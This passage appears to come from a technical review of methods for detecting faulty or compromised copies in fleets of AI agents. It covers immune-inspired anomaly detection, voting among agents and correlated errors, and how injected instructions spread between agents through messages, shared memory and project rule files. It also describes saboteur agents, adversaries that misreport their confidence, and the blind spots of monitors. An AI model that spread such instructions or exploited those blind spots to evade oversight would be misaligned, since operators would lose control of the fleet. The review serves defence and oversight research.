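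The main test was on sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers wrote 112 messages that varied in features such as length and forwarding, and these produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the record of normal behaviour needed only about 1,500 entries. They then compared it with attacks and errors, and did the same for an attack on a printing program, which had its own record. The results for a window of 11 calls were:

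| What the researchers traced | Share of abnormal sequences |
|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail add text to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack that overflows sendmail's memory through the system log (four runs) | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack on the printing program | 2.2% |
| Attack through an old mail alias that unpacks files | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.6% and 2.7% |
| Two mail accounts that forward to each other in a loop | 2.3% |
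| Other programs, compared with sendmail's record | 4.7% to 38.0% |

The method detected every attack, but the percentages don't show how serious each one was. An alarm set at 2% would have gone off for the forwarding loop, a harmless configuration mistake, and missed the successful attack through the mail alias. The study also provides little evidence about false positives. The researchers added every new pattern from their test messages to the record, so those messages could not cause an alarm. The researchers had also not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use.

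The study takes only its vocabulary and general principles from immunology, despite the "sense of self" in its title. It stores the normal patterns themselves and flags everything else, so it does not use negative selection. Aickelin and Cayzer call its method positive selection. They note that an incomplete record of normal behaviour tends to cause false alarms, while too few detectors in negative selection tend to cause missed intrusions. The 1996 study does keep the idea of making machines different. Each site would build a record from its own software and habits, so an intrusion that looked normal at one site might stand out at another.

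An agent's log of tool calls resembles a trace of system calls, and the order of the calls can reveal a fault. Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code relied on such a change in order, from researching first to editing first. But Forrest and colleagues expected short sequences to be stable because most programs consist of fixed code, with system calls at fixed places, whereas a language model chooses each action afresh. A copy that only matches invoices to orders may still have a small set of normal sequences, but a copy that does open-ended research may produce new ones every day.

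The method would also miss some attacks, no matter how good the record was. Forrest and colleagues did not expect to catch an intruder who logs in with another user's account, because the programs then behave normally. A compromised copy with valid credentials could go undetected for much the same reason.

### Reacting to damage

Negative selection and records of normal sequences both respond to anything unfamiliar. The immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in her danger theory that the immune system instead responds to signs of damage. This would explain why it does not attack food or gut bacteria, although both are foreign, and why it does not react when the body's own tissues change over a lifetime.

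In Aickelin and Cayzer's account, a cell that dies an unnatural death sends out a distress signal. Other cells collect nearby material and present it to lymphocytes, the white blood cells that recognise specific targets. A lymphocyte becomes active only if it receives a match with the material and a confirmation of danger together. If it keeps getting the match without the confirmation, it dies. Lymphocytes may therefore attack harmless material near the damage for a while, but the ones that respond to it disappear once the danger has passed.

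For computers, Aickelin and Cayzer suggest danger signals such as abnormal memory use, inappropriate disk activity, programs that end abnormally and unexpectedly frequent file changes. The "nearby" material could be whatever was active at about the same time. A new program that does no damage would not trigger a response, so the operator would not need a complete map of normal behaviour.

In a fleet of programming agents, the danger signal might be a sudden rise in failed tests. The system would then list the documents, packages and messages that the affected copies had read in the previous hour. Most of these would be harmless, and the operator could clear those that also appeared in the records of copies whose tests still passed. A poisoned document would keep appearing in the records of copies whose tests failed.

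This approach is especially useful for shared faults, because it does not need healthy copies for comparison. For example, after Anthropic changed Claude Code's prompt in April 2026, a measure of damage such as how often users undid the agent's edits could have risen across the whole fleet at once.

The drawback is that damage must occur and be visible before the system can respond. A copy that sends private data to an attacker may leave every test passing and every file intact. Some damage is also legitimate, as a surgical cut is, so a copy with orders to delete old files should not set off an alarm. Aickelin and Cayzer also warn that the response should not produce further danger signals. If an operator abruptly shuts down a copy that others depend on, the other copies' requests to it will fail, and the system may misclassify those failures as a spreading attack.

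The 2002 paper proposes these ideas but does not test them. In *Danger Theory* (2003), Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues wrote that immunologists still understood little about the nature of the signals. A research project that began in 2004 brought immunologists and computer scientists together to turn the theory into working algorithms. The best known is the dendritic cell algorithm, named after the cells that present material to lymphocytes. *Artificial Immune Systems* (2010), a survey of the field, lists applications that include insider attacks, hijacked computers and robot security. A fleet operator would still have to choose the danger signals, which is probably the hardest part for agents whose mistakes look like ordinary work.

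### Robots that compare their neighbours

Robot swarms are closer to a fleet of agents, because they are many similar machines doing the same job. In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017), simulated robots judged one another by how common each robot's behaviour was, without being told in advance what normal behaviour looked like.

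Each robot observed the others within a metre and described their behaviour with six yes-or-no features, giving 64 possible descriptions. Two features recorded whether the observed robot had close neighbours, and two recorded whether it was moving and whether it turned as it moved. The last two recorded whether it turned when others were near and when it was alone. The robots exchanged their observations and took a majority vote on each feature because their sensors were noisy.

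Every robot then simulated two kinds of immune cell, one that attacks and one that suppresses attacks. Both kinds multiplied in response to the descriptions, but the suppressing cells could multiply only alongside attacking cells. If a description was common, the suppressing cells came to dominate and the robot classed the behaviour as normal. If it was rare, the attacking cells dominated and the robot classed the behaviour as abnormal. The robots collected these results for nine seconds and then voted on which of their neighbours were faulty. The study takes its mathematical model from immunology, as well as its vocabulary.

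In the main experiment, 19 healthy robots and one faulty robot moved around a three-by-three-metre arena. The researchers tested each of seven faults 20 times in each of five normal tasks. In the four tasks where all healthy robots behaved alike, such as gathering or flocking, the swarm identified the faulty robot 89% of the time for five of the faults. These included stuck wheels and proximity sensors that gave random readings. The rate was 55% when the proximity sensors always read zero, and 32% when the sensors for other robots' distance and direction gave wrong values.

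Many of the misses occurred because a robot with a broken sensor behaves normally as long as its task does not use that sensor. When the robots searched for resources and carried them home, the swarm found faulty distance-and-direction sensors only 1% of the time, because robots did not use them for much of that task. In other runs, the healthy robots moved out of the faulty robot's way, which prevented the collisions that would have revealed the fault. Agents that correct a peer's mistakes without reporting them could hide a fault in the same way.

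When all 20 robots were healthy, the swarm classed them correctly 97% to 99% of the time. In a fleet of 10,000 copies, a 2% error rate would put about 200 healthy ones under suspicion at any moment. Some false positives came from robots whose behavior was unusual only because they took longer than the others to find the flock. These results all come from simulation. Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) later applied the approach to real robots in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots Based on Behavioral Outlier Detection*.

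### When the common behaviour is the faulty one

In an earlier study, *To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological* (2015), Tarapore, Lima and colleagues used a similar method in which each of 20 simulated robots observed its ten nearest neighbours. The robots could flag one that stopped moving, as if its battery had died, but they accepted stopping as normal when all 20 did it.

The researchers wanted this result, because a swarm may have good reasons to change its behaviour and should not then treat every member as faulty. But the method cannot tell a deliberate change from a failure that affects every member. In a fleet of agents, a new version of the model would not set off thousands of false alarms, but a bad system prompt shared by every copy would go undetected.

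Even a minority of faulty robots can make a fault look normal. Tarapore and colleagues set the model so that a robot accepted any behaviour it saw in more than one of its ten neighbours, so two robots with the same fault could be enough. The routing fault in Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its worst. If the same shares of a fleet had been faulty and an observer had looked at ten copies at random, a faulty copy in the group would have had at least one faulty companion about 7% of the time at first and 79% of the time at the peak. The method would have worked best when the fault was rare and stopped working as it spread. An operator could require more than two copies to show a behaviour before accepting it as normal, but would then get more false positives from healthy copies with unusual tasks.

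Healthy robots sometimes adapted to the faulty one. In several runs, a robot with a simulated fault moved in a straight line and the others flocked around it, and its behaviour then matched theirs. Agents that read each other's messages could similarly adopt a faulty peer's plan, and comparing the agents afterwards would not reveal the fault.

Gradual wear is another problem for comparisons with the majority. O’Keeffe (2025), in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms with an artificial antibody population model*, points out that researchers in earlier studies broke a few robots suddenly and left the rest in perfect condition. Real robots all collect dust and wear out, though at different speeds. If nobody repairs them in time, the swarm's model of normal behaviour also degrades, which makes the next fault harder to detect. Long-running copies of an agent could drift together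 in the same way.

O'Keeffe's own method is based on a model of how populations of antibodies grow and shrink. Each "antibody" is a short recording of a robot's behaviour, which the robot compares with its own recent behaviour and that of its neighbours. The method can also use a stored library of recordings known to show faults, so it does not rely entirely on the swarm being healthy. In simulations with up to 20 robots whose motors and sensors gradually wore out, the swarm kept an average of 70% to 97% of its ideal performance, depending on the conditions. O'Keeffe argues that swarms still need models of normal behaviour from outside the group to catch faults that affect most of its members. A fleet of agents similarly needs an outside reference to catch faults its members share.

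### Using these methods for language-model agents

These experiments used files, ordinary programs and robots, so their success rates do not carry over directly to agents built on language models. Comparing neighbours is probably the easiest method to adapt, because an operator can log every tool call exactly, whereas a robot in the 2017 study had to estimate its neighbours' behaviour with noisy sensors. The features compared might include whether a copy runs tests before it reports success, contacts a new address or starts other copies.

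Random detectors are less useful here. Raw text varies too much for a practical set of detectors to cover. If the operator instead reduces each copy's behaviour to 20 yes-or-no features, there are only about a million possible descriptions, and a computer can easily store all the normal ones. Generating detectors at random then has little use except to give different monitors different blind spots.

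Some defences can also sound immunological without using any of these algorithms. Forrest and colleagues suggested that a computer immune system could include "memory cells" that store the signatures of known intrusions. For agents, the equivalent would be a shared list of jailbreaks, to which any copy could add a text that had fooled it. The list could protect the other copies from that text within seconds, but it would work like an ordinary virus scanner and would not recognise a new attack.

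## Experiments on voting among copies and on shared errors

Methods that rely on agreement work only while most members of a group are sound, or at least fail in different ways. Researchers have started to test this on groups of language-model agents. Some put faulty or hostile agents into a small group and record whether the others still reach the right answer. Others measure how often models make the same mistakes, because the more errors the copies in a fleet share, the less evidence their combined votes provide.

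### Faulty agents in small groups

Under the classical bound, fewer than a third of a group may be Byzantine. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported much better results for language models in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, where groups of seven agents often gave the right answer even though six members were "malicious". The agents solved school-level maths problems from the GSM8K collection, shared their answers over a network and revised them. The group was right in 70% to 90% of rounds, depending on the shape of the network. On a second task, which tested how agents handle questions that may be unsafe, the range was 10% to 90%.

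The six agents labelled malicious were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, trying to answer the same questions as the one honest agent, GPT-4o-mini. Before any discussion, 63% to 71% of the seven agents' answers to the maths problems were correct, so the six must have been right at least 57% of the time, even if the honest agent never made a mistake. A typical group therefore started with a correct majority. Each task also had only ten questions, which the researchers had picked to separate strong models from weak ones.

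Zheng and colleagues then built a method that weights answers by confidence. Agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. In one version, a small classifier estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. With this classifier, the group was right in every round on both tasks, although only one agent in seven had the right answer at the start. This version works more like a check on each answer than a vote, because the classifier could tell right answers from wrong ones 84% to 95% of the time. When the researchers instead asked the models to state their own confidence, the group was right in only 20% to 40% of rounds on the safety task.

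Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found almost the opposite. Their agents, built on two sizes of the open model Qwen3, each started with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and had to agree on any one of those numbers. In each round, every agent sent the others a proposal with a reason and then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents held the same valid number. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups of sixteen succeeded less often than groups of four (33.3% against 46.6%). With the larger model, merely mentioning that saboteurs might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

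The researchers then took eight honest agents and added one to four others with instructions to prevent agreement. A single saboteur made the success rate collapse. The saboteurs rarely got the group to settle on a wrong number, and most failed runs ran out of time. With four saboteurs, the stopping rule made it easy to cause a timeout because it required votes from two-thirds of the twelve agents, so all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

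The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. An agent can solve a maths problem alone and reject a peer's mistake by checking the arithmetic. In the second experiment, no number between 0 and 50 is better than another, so an agent can succeed only by guessing what the others will do. The experiments also defined success differently. Zheng and colleagues counted a round as correct if the group's answer was right, even if most agents still held a wrong one. In one star-shaped network, only 29% of the agents ended with the correct answer, yet the group's answer was right every time. Berdoz and colleagues required all the honest agents to hold the same number, so one undecided agent could make a run fail. The faults also differed in severity, since a weak model that tries to help is a much milder fault than an agent that tries to obstruct.

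The main lesson of the second experiment for fleet operators is to avoid letting agents negotiate. With no faulty agents, an ordinary program could finish the number game in one round by taking the lowest proposal. If copies have to agree on which of them edits a file, a program like this should choose, and the agents should vote only on questions that need judgement.

### When faulty agents lie about their confidence

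The confidence-weighted method assumes that a faulty agent reports its confidence honestly. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption in groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that sent a weak model's answers with a claimed confidence of 100%. On 100 fairly hard maths problems, the strong agents were right about 80% of the time on their own, but only 41% to 50% of the time after six rounds of the confidence-weighted method.

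Lee and colleagues proposed an alternative in which each agent judges the answers it receives:

1. The agent gives its own answer and each neighbour's answer a score for correctness.
2. It looks at the neighbours whose answers scored below its own, and discards up to a fixed number of the lowest (three in these experiments).
3. It rewrites its answer with the remaining ones in view, and the process repeats.

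With this method, the strong agents stayed close to their original accuracy, and the majority of the honest agents was right on 78% to 79% of the problems. However, running it with seven agents for six rounds takes 91 model calls per problem, compared with seven for a simple vote.

Another of their tests more closely resembles a fleet, because the honest agents were four copies of one recent model, GPT-5.6-sol. They faced three adversaries on problems from a mathematics competition. The honest majority was right on 10% of the problems with confidence weighting and on 93.3% with the new method. But all four copies had solved every problem before the discussion began, so a simple count of first answers would have scored 100%, with four correct votes against three wrong ones each time. Lee and colleagues designed their method for networks with no central counter, but the operator of a fleet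 can easily provide one, so it makes sense to collect the copies' votes before they read each other's messages.

### Treating wrong answers as crashes

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that relies heavily on voting. It splits a job into small steps and has five agents do each one. A program groups the answers by meaning, and the largest group wins if it includes at least 60% of the agents. Otherwise the system adds more agents, up to thirteen. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million.

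The design treats a wrong answer as a crash fault, so 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f faults. Unlike a crashed machine, which sends nothing, a mistaken agent votes for its wrong answer. But 2f + 1 is still the right number for steps with a definite answer, because one trusted program collects all the votes.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that agents err independently. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least three out of five are wrong is

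10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.116%

For thirteen agents, the same calculation gives about one in a million. But Patel and colleagues also measured the correlation between agents' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the agents always fail together. The correlation was 0.42 at first, 0.18 once the agents sampled their answers more randomly, and 0.08 when they ran on different model families.

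Even 0.08 is far too high for the standard. The paper includes a bound for correlated errors, which treats the agents as sharing a single outcome in a fraction ρ of cases:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × (error rate of one agent)

With ρ = 0.08 and a 5% error rate, the second term of the bound alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate may be lower, since the bound is an upper limit, but it can guarantee 3.4 per million only if ρ is below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues put the tolerable correlation at about 0.99, apparently because they inverted a formula. They also report reaching 3.4 defects per million in three business applications, but confirming a rate that low would take millions of checked steps. They acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share.

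### How often errors coincide

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades earlier. Some had proposed making software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea using 27 versions that students at two universities had written independently. They ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

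Language models also tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Two Llama models with a common base chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong.

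Worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that this problem persists. In that study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

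These findings contradict another assumption behind the Six Sigma design, that mistaken agents give different wrong answers and so their errors cancel out. They also matter for monitors built on the same model as the agent they watch, because a monitor that makes the same mistake as the agent will mark the mistake as correct.

### The effective number of votes

A formula shows how quickly correlation between copies' errors reduces the value of extra copies. Suppose n copies answer a question, and let each copy's error be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Assume that every copy's error has the same variance σ² and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ.

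1. The variance of the total number of errors is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². That makes nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².
2. The share of copies that are wrong is this total divided by n, so its variance is the result above divided by n², or σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.
3. For m independent copies, the variance of the share would be σ²/m.
4. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent copies whose vote would be equally precise:

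m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 copies with ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so the fleet has about 3.3 effective votes. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, so a million copies with the same correlation would also have about 3.3 effective votes.

| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
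| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Copies of one model make correlated errors even when the serving software draws each answer at random. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, explain that the draws are independent for any one question, but some questions are harder for the model than others. If one copy gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard, so the other copies are more likely to get it wrong too. On GSM8K, 32 answers from one model gave 96% to 98% of the highest possible number of effective votes. Working backwards from this with the formula for effective votes gives a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and only about two effective votes.

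Panels of different models do not necessarily do much better than copies of one model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second set, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. The items were unusually ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with that majority.

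The effective number describes how precisely a vote measures the copies' average tendency, but it does not directly measure how often the majority is right. In each of the three made-up cases below, a copy is wrong 10% of the time on average and the correlation is 0.3, but a vote of 1,000 copies gives very different results.

| How a copy's errors are spread over tasks | Tasks on which the majority is wrong |
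|---|---|
| 37% chance of error on 27% of tasks, none on the rest | Almost none |
| Certain error on 3.2% of tasks, 7% chance on the rest | 3.2% |
| 55% chance of error on 11.8% of tasks, 4% chance on the rest | 11.8% |

In the last case, the vote is less accurate than a single copy. On the hard tasks, one copy is still right 45% of the time, but the majority is almost never right. An operator therefore needs to know how many tasks the typical copy is more likely to get wrong than right, and cannot work that out from a correlation coefficient alone.

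The estimate of ρ can also be wrong. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) gives a correlation of about 0.52 for five models, or 1.6 effective votes, but it measures correlation between the models' answers rather than their errors. Accurate models' answers correlate even if their errors do not, because the models agree when they are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) addresses this in a study of models that judge whether responses are correct. It computes the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses, and two models that had looked unusually correlated then turned out to be much like the others. The formula also assumes that all voters have equally variable errors, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. That is reasonable for copies doing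 the same job but less so for a mix of strong and weak models.

### What a vote among copies can catch

Voting among copies works well against random errors. Suppose each copy gets a task right 80% of the time, and the copies differ only in their random draws. The chance that at least four out of seven are wrong is about 3%, compared with 20% for one copy. If each copy instead has an 80% chance of being wrong, because the question contains a trap that the model usually falls for, at least four of the seven will be wrong about 97% of the time.

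A vote can also protect against individual faults. If one copy runs on a faulty chip or has a false entry in its private memory, the other copies outvote it. A copy that is often in the minority is a candidate for closer inspection. This works only if the other voters do not share the fault. Copies that have the same bad system prompt or have read the same poisoned document will agree on the wrong answer, and the minority may then include the only healthy copies.

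A split vote is useful even when nobody knows which side is right, because it identifies a task worth a better check. On Kohli's main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were unanimous on 319, and those answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall. An operator could act on unanimous answers and send the rest to a person, but unanimity is not enough for a payment or a deletion. The models were unanimously wrong on 29 items, when even one such case would have been very unlikely if their errors were independent.

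There is little reason to use many voters. With a correlation of 0.3, ten copies give about four-fifths as many effective votes as a thousand. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring the correlation from four answers per question and using it to decide how many answers to collect. On mathematics, question answering and language understanding tasks, this method was 96% to 103% as accurate as using 32 answers. Copies not needed for voting could work on other tasks.

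### Mixing prompts, models and sources

The easiest way to reduce the correlation is to give copies of the same model different prompts. Yu and colleagues tried this with five models on twelve benchmarks, and the correlation fell in 55 of the 60 combinations, by 16% on average. A fall of that size would lower a correlation of 0.3 to about 0.25 and raise the ceiling on effective votes from 3.3 to 4.0. That's worth having because it takes almost no extra work, but even a large fleet would still have only about four effective votes.

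He and Yu tested a more thorough mixture. In their method, Semantic Quorum Assurance, a group of models reviews each change that an agent proposes to a computer system. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some roles have a veto. He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates, kept 400 for testing and reported results on those with a clear right answer:

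| Who checked the proposed change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A program with fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A group of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A mixed group with the same general role | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| A mixed group with different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The group of copies approved slightly more unsafe changes than the single agent did, so the extra reviewers added no safety. The full mixture approved only about two unsafe changes in 600 trials. He and Yu built the group of copies entirely from the smallest commercial model in the study, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, and a group of stronger copies might have done better.

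The fourth row suggests that much of the benefit came from the specialised roles. Reviewers with specific things to look for caught dangers that the same mix of models missed with a general prompt. An operator with only one model can also use specialised roles, although He and Yu did not test them without different models. Vetoes also helped. Without them, the full mixture approved 3.7% of unsafe changes.

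He and Yu also simulated raising the correlation between the reviewers' errors from 0 to 1. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% to 8.4% for the mixed group and from 4.9% to 21.0% for the copies. Kim and colleagues found that better models make more similar mistakes, so an operator should measure this correlation again whenever one of the models changes. The low rate of 0.3% comes from invented scenarios, and real changes may contain dangers that none of the roles covers.

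Adding weaker models can make a simple vote worse, as happened with the fifteen models on Colombian law. It's therefore usually better to give a second model a veto than an equal vote. Its mistakes then cause delays but can't help approve an action that the stronger model rejected. The working fleet can still use a single model, which keeps its copies easy to compare.

Even very different models offer little protection if they all read the same false information. Zanolini tested twelve small monitors that checked payments, pairing each of four models with each of three sources: an invoice, the company's own record of the supplier and the supplier's website. Sharing a source was a good predictor of which monitors would fail together under attack (rank correlation 0.698), while sharing a model hardly predicted it at all (0.010). Part of this follows from the design, since a forged invoice can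 mislead only the monitors that read invoices. Attack texts also often worked on models they were not written for. All 38 notes written to make one or two specific models block correct payments worked on Ministral, a small open model, whichever models they targeted.

Stronger models showed the same pattern when Zanolini tested them on a sample of these attacks. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave identical verdicts in all 1,020 cases, and each was wrong exactly when its source was forged. Replacing one model with another would not have changed any verdict, but a second source would have exposed the forgery.

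Zanolini compared ordinary vote counting among the twelve small monitors with a rule that approved a payment only if the monitors in favour had read at least two different sources. The two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best counting rule blocked 7.4%. Both approved about 0.1% of fraudulent payments.

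## Experiments on compromise that spreads between agents

The voting experiments all started with a fixed number of faulty agents. In a working fleet that number can grow, because a compromised copy can pass an attacker's instructions to healthy ones. The operator then has to isolate compromised copies faster than the compromise spreads. Finding the copy that started the spread also helps, but by then it may behave much like the copies it misled.

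### How a harmful instruction travels

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs, such as reviewing literature or operating a robot. They gave the manager agent a normal research task and, after the agents had processed two messages, sent one of the other agents an instruction that would wreck the equipment. In one run, the chemistry adviser received it and told the modelling specialist to drop everything for an urgent job. The specialist told the manager, the manager told the robot operator to get ready, and the robot operator ran the program that caused an explosion.

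Each of these messages looked like ordinary delegation, and the agent that did the damage was following its own manager's instructions. The researchers ran each of five then-current OpenAI models 36 times. Without any defence, 23% of the runs ended in an explosion. GPT-4o-mini was the most vulnerable model, with explosions in half of its runs.

The agents mostly reworded the instruction as they passed it on, so a filter that looks for the original text or a shared list of known jailbreaks would miss many of the later versions.

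Researchers had already shown in 2024 that this kind of spread was possible. In Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, the compromise spread through ordinary messages between agents. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues reported that a single image could jailbreak a million agents, with the number of compromised agents growing exponentially. Peigné and colleagues describe the environment in *Agent Smith* as abstract and unrealistic, so they built a laboratory where agents had roles and a shared goal. Later attacks spread more than instructions. In Yang and colleagues' CORBA attack, blocking behaviour spreads from agent to agent, and the agents stop doing useful work.

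Shared memory and files can carry an instruction between copies that never message each other. If many copies share a memory, any of them could retrieve a poisoned entry that another saved. Programming agents also load rule files from a project folder when they start work, so a compromised copy that can edit one of these files can pass instructions to every copy that later opens the project.

An agent's notes can also come to seem more authoritative over time. Many systems merge old memories into shorter ones, and the merged note may keep a claim but lose the limits on its source's authority. A stranger's suggestion on a web page can then look like an established fact. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that this happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority stopped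 the resulting unauthorised actions.

### When spread dies out

A simple model from epidemiology shows how quickly an operator has to act. Suppose each compromised copy compromises β others per hour, and the operator isolates it after T hours on average. If I copies are compromised at some moment, they add βI new ones per hour while the operator removes I/T per hour. The number therefore changes at a rate of

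dI/dt = (β − 1/T) × I

This is negative when βT is below 1. The product βT is the average number of other copies that one compromised copy compromises before it is isolated. If it is below 1, each generation of compromised copies is smaller than the last and the spread dies out.

One compromised copy leads to 1 + βT + (βT)² + … compromised copies in total, counting itself. If βT is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − βT). With β = 2 per hour, the operator has to isolate copies in under 30 minutes on average to keep βT below 1.

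| Average time to isolation | βT | Result of one compromised copy when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.33 | 1.5 compromised copies in total, on average |
| 15 minutes | 0.5 | 2 in total |
| 25 minutes | 0.83 | 6 in total |
| 30 minutes | 1 | The threshold |
| 45 minutes | 1.5 | Active cases double about every 62 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2 | Active cases double about every 42 minutes |

An operator who only just beats the threshold can still lose many copies. Taking 25 minutes instead of 15 triples the average damage, even though the spread dies out in both cases.

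An outbreak can also die out by luck while few copies are compromised. If isolation times are exponentially distributed, an outbreak that starts with one copy has a 1/(βT) chance of dying out even above the threshold. That chance is one in two when isolation takes an hour on average. A fleet that has survived one incident may therefore still isolate copies far too slowly. If ten copies read the same poisoned page at the start, the chance that the outbreak dies out falls to about one in a thousand.

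The value of 2 is only an illustration, but message traffic gives some idea of what β could be. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, each agent sent about three messages per hour on average. If every message had one reader and always compromised it, β would be about 3 and the operator would have 20 minutes to isolate a compromised copy. If only a quarter of readers were compromised, the limit would be about 80 minutes. An operator can therefore partly make up for slower isolation by making copies harder to compromise, and vice versa.

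### Where agent networks depart from the model

The model assumes that all copies have about the same number of contacts. Suppose instead that a fleet is divided into groups of 100 workers and one coordinator, and workers can message only coordinators. A compromised worker compromises 0.1 coordinators per hour, and a compromised coordinator compromises 40 workers per hour. The operator then has 30 minutes to isolate a compromised copy, because the relevant rate is √(0.1 × 40) = 2 per hour. The average over all copies is about 0.5 per hour, which would wrongly give a limit of two hours. If isolation took one hour, each compromised worker would compromise 0.1 coordinators on average, and these would compromise 4 more workers, so the number of compromised workers would quadruple every two steps. An operator with this kind of fleet would do best to watch the coordinators most closely.

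Shared storage causes a bigger problem, because a poisoned note stays active after the operator has isolated its author. For example, a copy with β = 2 that the operator isolates after 15 minutes compromises 0.5 others through messages, which is below the threshold. If it also leaves a note that compromises one reader every four hours, and nobody deletes the note for a day, that adds 6 more. The copy's total is then 6.5, and the spread grows. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have studied recovery from this kind of lingering influence much less than the spread itself. Agents can also leave notes in places not intended as shared memory. In 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had left one another messages in a package manager.

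Replacement copies of an agent are not immune, unlike people who recover in many disease models, so an operator who keeps starting them keeps supplying new targets. A compromised copy may also pass on the instruction that compromised it to any copies it starts.

The model also treats each contact as independent of earlier ones. Peigné and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can shift after several messages that repeat or contradict each other. A copy that ignores a strange request from one peer may accept it from the third, which would speed up the later stages of an outbreak. Earlier messages can also make agents more resistant. In one of their runs, the first agent was compromised, but its message made the others suspicious. They warned one another, and the spread stopped without any action by an operator.

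### Anomaly scores over a network of messages

To find the source, most recent detectors treat the agents as a graph, in which each agent is a point and a line connects any two that exchange messages. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the method that later studies usually compare themselves with. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each agent's replies and messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
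2. A graph neural network combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it talks to. An odd reply may be harmless on its own but suspicious if the neighbours have begun to echo it.
3. A classifier, trained on examples in which the researchers had labelled the attackers, estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised.
4. The system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

The researchers tested the method on agents connected in chains, trees, stars and random networks, and it also worked on larger groups than those it was trained on. Its main weakness is that it must be trained on labelled attacks, and an operator will rarely have examples of a new attack in advance.

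Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, trained a detector on normal conversations alone. For each agent it combines the embedding of the agent's own reply with the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole group. To create artificial attackers, the researchers took normal embeddings and pushed them in random directions, by a distance proportional to their original size. A small network then learned to place normal agents close together and the altered ones far from them. In use, the anomaly score of agent i among N agents is

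s(i) = −(1/N) × [sim(i, 1) + sim(i, 2) + … + sim(i, N)]

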